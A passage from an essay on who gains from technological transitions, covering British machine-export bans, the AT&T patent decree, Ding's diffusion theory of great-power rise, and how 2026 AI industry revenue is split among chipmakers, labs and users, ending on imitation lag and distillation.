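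Juhász and colleagues conclude that access to technical knowledge was probably necessary for industrialisation but not sufficient. The evidence for "necessary" is thin, because Japan is the only country outside the West that both translated on this scale and industrialised. The case does support the view that books were a useful part of a larger programme. The Japanese state supplied a complementary asset that private firms would not, while British inventors could not charge Japanese readers for the ideas in the books.

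### Britain's bans on emigration and machine exports

Britain had spent much of the previous two centuries trying to keep such knowledge at home. The bans covered the whole country, so there is no clean comparison group to show how quickly British technology would have spread without them.

*Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) traces the policy through the records of the Board of Trade, the government body that coordinated much of it. An act of 1718 restricted the emigration of skilled craftsmen. The government was then most concerned about losing iron founders and watchmakers, according to a history published by Grove Atlantic. Between 1774 and 1786 Parliament extended the bans to textile machinery, metalworking tools and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. In 1799 it also outlawed enticing coal miners abroad.

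Foreign governments had given Parliament reason to worry. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who worked for the French government for decades. He collected tools and samples in England and persuaded experienced workers to move to France. Before the Revolution, the French state paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders. Private firms recruited too. A mill owner in Toulouse brought in 12 engineers from Britain, and other French firms hired four of them after they built his mill.

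British customs officers had little chance of keeping machinery or people in the country. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a summary of Jeremy's research, reports that smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even insure it against seizure. People could leave even more easily. Samuel Mearbeck, who had left England with his cutlery tools, wrote from Boston in 1817 that American customs officers asked how he had done this without swearing a false oath. He replied with a line from a satirical poem that blames whoever imposes an oath, and they laughed.

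The policy also became harder to defend. In 1824 Parliament allowed artisans to emigrate but kept restrictions on exporting machinery, so British engineers could legally go abroad and build machines that their former employers could not freely export. The Board of Trade considered applications to export particular machines until Parliament repealed the remaining ban in 1843. The restrictions suited cotton manufacturers, who feared foreign competitors, but reduced machine makers' sales. Jeremy concludes that the bans became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable, despite the ingenuity of the officials who administered them.

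Some workers who emigrated kept their ties to Britain. English lacemakers who settled in northern France could sell there without paying duties or smugglers, but they still bought machines and cotton yarn and recruited workers in the English Midlands. Some of the gains from technology that had left Britain therefore went to British suppliers.

The bans may still have slowed diffusion. Juhász argues that France could get blueprints and a few engineers, but not the large numbers of experienced workers who knew how to run the machines well. Pseudoerasmus doubts that the bans mattered much, because they were porous and because New England later used more advanced textile machinery than Lancashire. The New England comparison is weak evidence, since the fully automatic loom arrived about half a century after Britain repealed its last ban.

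Britain's bans remained in force throughout the blockade, yet the number of spindles in the French Empire more than tripled once British yarn became harder to get. The bans therefore cannot have been the main obstacle to acquiring machines. They may have done more to delay the spread of practical experience. That would fit the low productivity of French mills, but decades of protection from British competition would also fit it.

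### AT&T's patents

AT&T's Bell System ran most of the American telephone network and made its own equipment. Scientists at its research laboratory, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947. In 1949 the US government sued, accusing Bell of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement that required Bell to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones.

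Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched Bell's patents with comparable patents from other owners and used later citations to measure how much innovation built on each group. They found that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation building on Bell's patents, which they had estimated at 17 percent in an earlier version of the paper (2017). Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

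Innovation increased only outside telecommunications. Inside the industry, competitors could now use Bell's inventions for free but still had few customers, because Bell's telephone companies bought equipment from Bell's manufacturer. Bell had lost control of the innovation but kept what Teece calls the complementary assets.

The decree also kept Bell out of most businesses other than telecommunications. Small companies in other industries gained free use of Bell's patents and no longer had to fear Bell as a competitor. The 17 percent may reflect both changes.

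The estimate is also an average over all of Bell's patents, so it doesn't measure what happened to the transistor. Bell had been selling transistor licences since 1952, for an advance of $25,000 against royalties, and firms such as Texas Instruments were already making transistors before the decree. Free licences probably mattered most to companies that could not easily afford the fee.

Citations again don't show who made money, and the matched patents may be an imperfect control group. If some inventors switched from another company's technology to Bell's because Bell's was now free, citations to the matched patents would fall and the effect would look too large. Because the decree ended royalties on inventions Bell had already made, the study can't show how much firms would cut research if they expected the same treatment.

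### Whether states or firms held technology back better

In these cases, the firm was better than the nation at keeping its technology from others. Bell's patents had discouraged innovation by others enough that it rose noticeably when the decree removed this barrier, and even then Bell could keep competitors out of telephone equipment. Britain could not stop its machines or engineers from leaving the country.

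Part of the reason is that Bell had an easier task. It could sue identifiable companies in American courts, while British officials had to find machine parts in ships' cargoes and stop people with technical knowledge from leaving. Bell also controlled the main customers for telephone equipment, whereas Britain had no similar control over foreign buyers of textile machinery. A state with stronger means of enforcement might do better than Britain. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* notes that many foreign firms now obey American export controls for fear of penalties.

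Most firms lack Bell's advantages. Bell itself depended on the state, which granted its patents and then, in a single settlement, cancelled its right to charge for them. The comparison is also rough, because nobody has measured how many years Britain's bans delayed its rivals.

The blockade isolates the effect of relief from a leader's competition more convincingly than the other cases isolate their mechanisms. The AT&T decree comes close to isolating the effect of patents, at least outside telecommunications. The evidence on know-how is less clean, but in both France and Japan it suggests that people with access to a technology still needed years of practice, instruction or reading to gain much from it. Governments found it easier to supply this know-how than to stop it from spreading.

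## How nations fared in three past transitions

To explain why Britain rose in the world economy and why the United States overtook it, researchers compare whole countries, because a blockade or a court order can show only how one policy affected one industry. These comparisons show very large shifts in shares of world output, though population growth accounts for much of them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that Britain and the United States led because they spread general-purpose technologies through their economies better than their rivals did. The timing of their growth mostly fits his argument, but with only three cases, other explanations fit too.

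### Shares of output and income per head

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated how world manufacturing, including handicrafts, was divided among countries. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives these percentages:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
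| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Japan | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| India and Pakistan | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

Rogers State University's *World Capitalism* puts Britain's share of industrial production at 32 percent in 1870, higher than any figure in Bairoch's series, and at 14 percent just before the First World War. Both series show Britain's share falling in the late nineteenth century.

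Manufacturing is only part of an economy. Angus Maddison, another economic historian, estimated total output, adjusted for price differences between countries. The shares below are the national totals in *Angus Maddison statistics of the ten largest economies by GDP (PPP)* divided by his world totals. Income per head is in 1990 international dollars, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| | Share of world GDP, 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | Income per head, 1820 | 1870 | 1913 |
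|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5% | 9% | 8% | $1,700 | $3,200 | $4,900 |
| United States | 2% | 9% | 19% | $1,300 | $2,400 | $5,300 |
| Germany | 4% | 7% | 9% | $1,100 | $1,800 | $3,600 |
| Japan | 3% | 2% | 3% | $700 | $700 | $1,400 |
| China | 33% | 17% | 9% | $600 | $500 | $600 |
| India | 16% | 12% | 8% | $500 | $500 | $700 |

China's share fell by almost three quarters, but its total output was about 6 percent higher in 1913 than in 1820, so its loss was nearly all relative. India's manufacturing per head fell from 7 in 1750 to 2 in 1913 on Bairoch's index, which Macmillan's *National and International Variations* reproduces, while Maddison estimates that Indian income per head rose slightly after 1870. On these figures, India lost most of an industry without becoming poorer on average, though the decline hurt its weavers.

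Among groups of countries, new settler economies gained the most. Silicon Canals reports from Maddison's tables that the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand raised their combined share of world output from 1.9 percent in 1820 to 21.7 percent in 1913, while Western Europe's share rose from 23.6 to 33.5 percent.

### Did Britain's share rise eightfold?

Some accounts of Britain's rise say that its share of world output increased eightfold. The estimates of Maddison, in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, do produce that number, but only for a period that starts in 1500 and ends in 1870. To see what lies behind it, one can split a country's share of output into two parts:

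$$\text{share of output} = \text{share of population} \times \frac{\text{income per head}}{\text{world income per head}}$$

| United Kingdom, including Ireland | 1500 | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world population | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Income per head, as a multiple of the world average | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Share of world output | 1.1% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 9.1% |

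The share rose about eightfold from 1500 to 1870. By 1870 it was three times its 1700 level, but only about three quarters above its 1820 level. Most of the increase therefore came before steam had much effect on British productivity.

The figure for 1500 is also the least reliable. *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) describes its estimates for the centuries before 1820 as more conjectural, and Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, refers to "guesstimation" in Maddison's data before 1870. If Britain's share in 1500 was 1.5 percent instead of 1.1, the increase is sixfold.

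Population accounts for about half of the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output between 1500 and 1870. Over that period, its share of the world's people grew 2.7 times and its relative income per head grew 2.9 times. Before industrialisation, a country's economic size mostly followed its population (The Geography of Transport Systems, *Share of the World's GDP, 1CE*), so a country could gain a larger share just by having more people. The United States is the extreme example. Its share of world output rose more than tenfold between 1820 and 1913, a larger rise than Britain's in a quarter of the time. Most of this rise came from population, as its share of the world's people rose almost sixfold and its relative income per head less than twofold.

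*Economy of the British Empire* describes the Empire as the world's largest economy in 1870, with about a quarter of world trade. Britain and India together produced 21 percent of world output that year, seven times Britain's own share in 1700. Most of that increase came from conquest, since India was already producing the output before Britain ruled it. The two countries' combined share was also 21 percent in 1820, and over the next fifty years Britain's share rose by about as much as India's fell.

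An eightfold rise fairly describes 370 years of British history, but it is a poor measure of what steam did. The rise in manufacturing alone was larger and matched the period of steam more closely, at about twelvefold between 1750 and 1880 on Bairoch's figures. Living standards rose more gradually. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, finds that British income per head grew by 0.48 percent a year from 1700 to 1870, slightly more than doubling. He thinks Britain pulled ahead largely because its economy seldom shrank.

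### Two theories of how technology raises a nation

The older theory in international relations holds that a nation rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, known as leading sectors. Its firms innovate first, sell to the world and collect monopoly profits until others catch up. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) argues instead that a nation rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy. He developed the thesis into a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

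In terms of the national sum from the first section, the leading-sector theory puts the gain mainly in F, the rents of the nation's firms. Ding puts it mainly in L, what workers and users gain. The two theories make different predictions:

| | Leading sectors | Diffusion of a general-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| When the nation pulls ahead | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| Source of its advantage | A near-monopoly on innovation | Faster and wider adoption |
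| Where productivity grows | In a few new industries | In many industries, old and new |
| Helpful institutions | Elite science and research | Broad training of ordinary engineers |

The last row concerns skill infrastructure, Ding's term for the schools, professions and standards that supply many people able to apply a technology. A brilliant chemist can found an industry, but thousands of workshops can use a new machine tool only if each has someone who can install and fix it.

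Breadth could matter so much because a small gain across much of the economy can add more to growth than a large gain in one industry. An industry that makes up 5 percent of the economy and raises its productivity by 10 percent a year adds half a percentage point to national growth. A technology that raises productivity by 1 percent a year in 60 percent of the economy adds 0.6 points. The small industry also has to keep up its extraordinary pace, and part of its gain goes to foreign buyers as its prices fall.

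### Britain, with iron and machinery

The leading-sector theory predicts that Britain pulled ahead soon after the cotton inventions of the 1760s and 1770s, driven by cotton profits. Diffusion theory predicts a later and broader acceleration, as many trades adopted iron machinery.

Ding finds the later and broader pattern. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a summary of Ding's book, reports that total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame. Ding attributes Britain's rise past France and the Netherlands to mechanisation, the factory system and a large supply of mechanics. The mechanics learned partly at mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures for working people.

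Steam, which he also considers, is a poor candidate for this period because Britain was ahead by 1840 and, by Crafts's estimates, steam had its largest effect after 1850. The best-known general-purpose technology of the Industrial Revolution can therefore have had only a modest part in Britain's rise, which people usually credit to it.

The timing does not settle the case against cotton. Cotton was a tiny industry in the 1780s and became Britain's main export only in the following decades, so a leading sector could also have had a delayed effect. Clark attributes large income gains to better textile production, which is hard to reconcile with the view that cotton was of minor importance. The thesis lists iron as both a candidate leading sector and a candidate general-purpose technology, so evidence that iron mattered supports Ding only if iron mattered through its use in other industries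 rather than through ironmasters' profits.

### The United States and Germany before 1914

Germany is the better test because the two theories seem to predict different winners. German firms dominated synthetic dyes, and German universities trained the world's best industrial chemists, so leading-sector theory predicts that Germany would take the lead from Britain. Diffusion theory predicts that the United States would, where machine tools made parts exact enough to be interchangeable. Gun makers adopted the method first, followed by makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars.

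By 1913 the United States had the highest income per head of the three. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts over several decades, and to American colleges and professional bodies that trained and organised large numbers of mechanical engineers. Electricity came too late to explain this lead, since American factories still made little use of electric motors in 1900.

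Bairoch's index of manufacturing per head, in which Britain in 1900 equals 100, makes the contrast with Germany less impressive:

| | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1913 | Increase, 1860–1913 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 | 38 | 69 | 126 | 6.0 times |
| Germany | 15 | 25 | 52 | 85 | 5.7 times |
| Britain | 64 | 87 | 100 | 115 | 1.8 times |

German industrial output per head grew almost as fast as American output, so the United States finished ahead mainly because it had started ahead. Germany also overtook Britain in total industrial output. According to the Modern History Sourcebook, Germany accounted for 17.7 percent of the world's production in 1913 and Britain for 14.0 percent. Germany therefore grew even if its strength in chemistry had limited benefits. The American advance on Britain was much larger, so Ding's explanation has more to account for in that comparison.

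Ding's explanation has a competitor in this case too. Broadberry finds that the United States and Germany overtook Britain in income per head less through manufacturing than through services and the movement of workers out of farming. If farm workers produce 50 and other workers 100, cutting the share of workers on farms from half to a fifth raises average output from 75 to 90, even if neither group becomes more productive. American manufacturing also had an early lead. Works in Progress' *The decline and fall of Britain* puts its lead over Britain in output per worker at 50 percent in 1870 and about 100 percent just before the First World War. About half of the eventual lead therefore existed before the period that Ding studies, although interchangeable parts may have helped to create that half as well.

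### The United States and Japan in computing

In the 1980s Japanese firms led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan's economy to overtake theirs, as the leading-sector theory would predict. But Japan's catch-up in income per head and productivity stalled in the 1990s, while American productivity growth picked up.

Ding's explanation is that American firms used computers more widely across the economy, including in services, than Japanese firms did. American universities had responded to computing with many new computer science degrees, which gave ordinary firms people who could write and adapt software. He finds that Japan's leading sectors grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990, but that America's lead in computer use widened during the 1990s.

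Japan is his most useful case because it clearly had the dominance that the rival theory treats as the cause, yet the predicted result never came. But Japan's stock and property markets also crashed in the early 1990s, its banks carried bad loans for a decade, and its working-age population began to shrink. Even a country with excellent software engineers might have stalled under those conditions.

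Ding also ran a statistical test on a much larger group of countries than the great powers. He found that countries with a broader base of software engineering skills tended to use computers more. In *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable on the book, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) say the chapter containing this test was meant to check whether the theory holds beyond the historical cases.

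The test covers only the first step of the argument, that skills lead to adoption. It can't show that adoption makes a country the economic leader, since most countries in such a sample were never contenders. The correlation also doesn't show whether skills or adoption came first. Countries with many computers have good reason to train programmers, and rich countries can afford more computers and more training.

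### Other explanations of Britain's lead

Ding's account starts once the machines exist. Several economic historians ask why the machines appeared in Britain at all, and some of their answers would also explain why Britain used them more.

Robert Allen argued in a 2009 book that Britain led because its labour was expensive and its coal was cheap. Machines that saved labour and burned coal were profitable only under those conditions. He calculated that buying a spinning jenny returned 38 percent a year in England and 2.5 percent in France, while in India the return was negative. On this view, French spinners ignored the jenny because it returned too little, not because they were backward.

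Allen's theory also explains why Britain's advantage didn't last. Suppose an engine burns 10 tons of coal to do work worth £15. It makes money where coal costs £1 a ton and loses money where coal costs £3. If engineers get the same work out of 4 tons, the fuel costs £4 where coal is cheap and £12 where it is expensive, so the engine is profitable in both places. British engineers improved engines to save coal at home, which also made steam attractive to countries with little coal.

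Allen's theory is weakest on wages. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider reported in 2019 that women who spun by hand in Britain earned much less than Allen had assumed, which removes much of the reason to buy a spinning jenny. Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda later compared English counties and found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skills plentiful. This counts against a theory based on expensive labour, though it doesn't refute a comparison between England and India.

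That result fits Mokyr's own explanation. He argues that Britain had unusually many people who could turn ideas into working machines, like the engineers and mechanics he studied with Meisenzahl, and a culture in which scientists and craftsmen talked to one another and shared what he calls "useful knowledge". The French often had the better scientists, but Britain took up several French inventions and made them work. Crafts (2014) describes British education and scientific capabilities in this period as still quite primitive, so if skills made the difference, people must have learned them mostly in workshops.

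Mokyr and Ding both stress skilled mechanics, but Mokyr gives more weight to the few percent at the top who made and perfected the machines, while Ding gives more to the number of people who could use them. These explanations are hard to tell apart using national figures, because a country with many good mechanics will usually have more exceptional ones too.

Looking further back, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued in 2005 that Atlantic trade after 1500 enriched merchants in countries where kings were too weak to monopolise it, mainly England and the Netherlands. The merchants then used their wealth to win limits on royal power and safer property. In Spain and Portugal the crown controlled the trade, and no such class emerged. The theory explains better than the others why north-western Europe was already pulling ahead well before the great inventions. It does less to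 explain why Britain overtook the Dutch, who had the merchants and the limited government first. Clark's doubts about whether Britain rewarded innovators better than earlier societies also count against it, though secure property could have encouraged trade and investment even if patents did little.

Kenneth Pomeranz argued that Britain was running short of land for food, fuel and fibre, and that coal near its cities and crops from the Americas got it past that limit. He estimated that by 1830 Britain would have needed about 23 million acres of pasture to replace its imported cotton with wool. Enslaved people in the American South grew much of that cotton. China's main coal deposits were far from the Yangzi Delta, which also had no comparable overseas source of cheap fibre.

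Pomeranz's argument is more convincing on why growth could continue than on why Britain grew first. The cotton industry needed raw cotton to keep expanding, but the United States, independent since 1776, sold it to any buyer, including France. And if the Yangzi Delta was already falling behind around 1700, as Broadberry and Zhai find, the divergence began before Britain made much use of coal in steam engines or cotton in mills.

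America's lead also has rival explanations. In 1990 the economic historian Gavin Wright pointed out that American manufactured exports relied heavily on minerals, and that in 1913 the United States was the largest producer of nearly every mineral that industry used. It also had almost 100 million people in one market without internal tariffs, so a factory could afford expensive special-purpose machines. Both facts would favour machine tools regardless of what the colleges taught. Ding's theory can accommodate both as reasons the technology spread, but skill infrastructure then becomes one of several causes of diffusion.

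Ding did test two other rival explanations in each case. One is that states innovate when foreign enemies threaten them. The other, known in political science as varieties of capitalism, is that market-driven economies are better at radical innovation and more coordinated ones at gradual improvement. He concludes that diffusion explains the cases better than leading sectors do. In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), he said the book isn't meant to explain Britain's rise completely. It examines how technology enabled Britain to lead, if technology drove the rise. Allen and Pomeranz could accept most of his account of that.

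### The reviewers' objections and Ding's reply

In the 2025 roundtable, Daniel Drezner accepted that earlier scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors, but called the theory useful only in retrospect, since applying it requires knowing in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. Ding replied that researchers can partly identify these technologies in advance. One method counts how many technological classes are represented among the patents that use a technology's vocabulary.

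Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen made a related complaint, that Ding should have specified in advance what good skill infrastructure looks like instead of inferring it from successful diffusion. He conceded that he hadn't. In his cases it ranged from night lectures for mechanics to degrees in computer science, and both served to broaden the engineering knowledge that a technology needs. If that function is all they share, it is hard to see how a country could have good skill infrastructure and still fail to adopt the technology, which is the kind of case that could prove the theory wrong.

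Drezner also found no politics in the book. Ding replied that the benefits of spreading a technology are thinly distributed over many people, while a policy to support one leading industry has a few large winners who will lobby for it. He suggested that decentralised systems of science and education may handle this imbalance better, but left the question to others.

David Kang offered a simpler explanation, that Japan never overtook the United States because it had far fewer people. He said the American population was almost three times Japan's in the 1990s. Ding corrected this to about double and replied that he cares about productivity as well as size. He said that at its peak in the early 1990s, Japan had about 85 percent of America's GDP per head and 71 percent of its total GDP.

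The 85 percent and 71 percent figures can't come from the same kind of comparison. With half of America's population and 85 percent of its income per head, Japan would have had an economy a little over 40 percent as large. The 71 percent makes sense only at market exchange rates, when the yen was very strong. Kang is therefore more right about size than the debate suggests, and Japan's economy was never close to America's. But population doesn't explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up, which is what Ding set out to explain. Kang blames Japan's reluctance to reform its economy, which may have been one reason firms there used computers less.

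Wei and Solingen also doubted that one can study diffusion country by country. A nation may depend on foreign platforms, standards or suppliers, and a leading power may choose to share its technology or withhold it. The theory treats adoption as something each country controls, but French cotton spinners had their opportunity in 1806 because of a war.

### How much three cases can prove

Three cases are very few for choosing between half a dozen explanations. Suppose, for illustration, that each observed outcome has a probability of 80 percent under diffusion theory and 40 percent under leading-sector theory. If the cases are independent, together they favour diffusion theory by $(0.8/0.4)^3$, or 8 to 1, which would be strong evidence. But researchers already know how history turned out when they decide which industries count as leading sectors and which technologies as general-purpose, and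 published lists of leading sectors conflict. If a fair advocate of leading-sector theory could have picked sectors that raise its figure to 70 percent, the ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1.

Besides the final result of each case, Ding checks when growth came, in which industries, and what engineers were learning. These checks aren't independent of one another, but they rule out some explanations. If a nation pulled ahead decades after a breakthrough and across many industries, a brief monopoly in one industry doesn't explain its lead. This conclusion is well supported for Britain and fairly well supported for the United States. There is much less evidence that skill infrastructure was the cause, rather than coal, minerals, market size or a banking crisis.

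### Leads that narrowed

None of these leads was permanent. On Bairoch's index, Britain's manufacturing output per head was more than four times Germany's in 1860 but only about a third higher in 1913. Over the same period, the United States went from a third of the British level to slightly above it. Britain's income per head kept growing, but the rate fell from about 2 percent a year to little more than 1 percent after 1873, and to 0.84 percent in the years before 1914, according to Works in Progress. Countries that follow can copy machines and methods that the leader had to work out, so Britain would have lost some of its lead whatever it did.

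By Maddison's estimates, America's share of world output also fell, from about 27 percent in 1950 to 22 percent in 1998. Japan's share rose from 3 to almost 8 percent over the same period, even though Japan never overtook the United States.

Much of the world took far longer to begin catching up. Britain's manufacturing output per head was 16 times China's in 1860 and 38 times China's in 1913, while Germany nearly closed its gap with Britain over the same period. Bénétrix finds that less industrialised countries as a group increased their manufacturing per head faster than more industrialised ones only between 1920 and 1990, and that industry spread fastest to poorer countries from 1950 to 1973.

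## How AI revenue and value are divided among companies and users

The AI transition has barely begun, but company accounts and surveys already give a rough picture of who is gaining. In 2026 chip suppliers earn most of the profit. The leading AI labs have fast-growing revenue but little or no profit, and users report benefits worth far more than they pay. This division could change quickly because much of the industry's money now comes from investors rather than customers.

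### From chip equipment to final users

The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, using optics from the German company Zeiss. TSMC manufactures chips with these machines, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory that AI chips need. Nvidia designs most AI chips. Cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, install the chips in data centres and rent the computing power to AI labs, which use it to train and run models. The labs sell subscriptions or charge by the token (a piece of text about the length of a short word). Firms build the models into their products and use them in their own work. Final users buy from those firms or use a chatbot directly, often for free.

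Some companies do several of these things. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs a cloud business and develops the Gemini models. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. A cloud company can therefore gain from a lab's growth even if the lab never makes a profit.

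The table shows revenue and profit along the chain. The Nvidia figures come from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the Anthropic figures from MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and the OpenAI figures from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). The figures for ASML, TSMC and Amazon come from their annual results for 2025 and include a lot of business unrelated to AI.

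| | Period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (chip equipment) | 2025 | €32.7 billion | €9.6 billion, net | 29% |
| TSMC (chip manufacturing) | 2025 | $122 billion | about $55 billion, net | 45% |
| Nvidia (chip design) | Quarter reported in November 2026 | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion, net | 56% |
| Amazon Web Services (cloud) | 2025 | $128.7 billion | $45.6 billion, operating | 35% |
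| Anthropic (AI lab) | Third quarter of 2026 | $16.95 billion | −$0.57 billion, operating | −3% |
| OpenAI (AI lab) | Third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | −$10.9 billion, adjusted operating | −109% |

In roughly the same three months, Nvidia's profit was more than twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. But Nvidia's customers buy most of their chips in anticipation of future sales. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* cites figures showing that the five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, with $660 billion forecast for 2026. Nvidia's profit therefore comes mostly from money invested in the expectation of AI revenue, and only partly from revenue AI has already earned. If the expected sales never come, Nvidia's customers will bear the loss, because they have already paid for the chips.

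No comparable figures exist for the firms that adopt AI, because their accounts don't separate the profit it brings from everything else they do.

### Revenue and losses at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). In the second quarter of 2026, its only profitable quarter out of seven, the company spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and kept about 8 cents as operating profit.

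Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss to $5 billion of short-term agreements for computing and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the non-cash charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is poor evidence that competition has squeezed its prices. (Its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is mostly an accounting effect, since its convertible debt became more valuable as the company did.)

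OpenAI's revenue grew almost 50 percent from the second quarter to the third and nearly tripled in a year. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion between the two quarters, but fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. The adjusted figure excludes $2.6 billion in stock compensation, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

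Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not directly comparable. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys $1 of tokens through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own cut of about 20 cents. If each company sold $1 billion of tokens directly and $1 billion through partners, Anthropic would report $2 billion in revenue and OpenAI would report about $1.2 billion.

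Investors expect the labs to keep a large part of the gains. In November 2026 Anthropic first sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic had expected a price between $70 and $78 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before. To justify that valuation, an investor who wants a 10 percent annual return and expects profits to grow 5 percent a year forever would need a first-year profit of $75 billion. Anthropic's total revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). Investors are therefore assuming that both sales and margins will rise a great deal. They made similar assumptions about internet companies in 2000 and were right about only a few.

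### How far behind the imitators are

How long a lab can charge extra for a better model depends on the imitation lag. Most estimates compare the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, with open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Epoch AI, a research group, collects several of its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models separately. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag from a public index of model quality.

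| | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | The open-weight GLM-5.2 and the first closed model with its score | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best open-weight and closed models on a broad index | 4 months |
| UK AISI, August 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
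| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | about 8 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. Developers can train models for well-known benchmarks, sometimes by accident when the questions end up in the training data. Two of the nine benchmarks CAISI used had questions that were not public.

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and how it compares with leading American models depends on the test. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It also ranked above both in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios took this ranking as a sign that the American lead had almost vanished (*Kimi K3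 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in January and its successor scores 60 in May. An open-weight model that scores 50 in April is three months behind. In June it is 10 points behind the frontier, and nobody yet knows how many months open-weight models will take to close that gap.

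A small gap in test scores can reflect a long gap in time. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, puts the US-China performance gap at around 3 percent. If frontier scores are rising slowly because models are already close to a test's maximum score, 3 percent can represent many months of work.

Epoch AI's broad measure of the lag behind the leading models rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on copying. But Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders. With that many competitors, the American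 leaders can expect at least one to follow them closely even if most of the others fail.

If a lab spends $2 billion developing a model and can charge a premium only until a cheap imitation arrives, it has to earn $500 million a month above the model's running costs to break even with a four-month lead. With an eight-month lead, it needs $250 million a month.

### Training on a rival's answers

A developer can shorten the lag through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends a strong model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce answers like the rest. This gives it finished examples of ways of reasoning that the strong model's makers had to discover through expensive trial and error.

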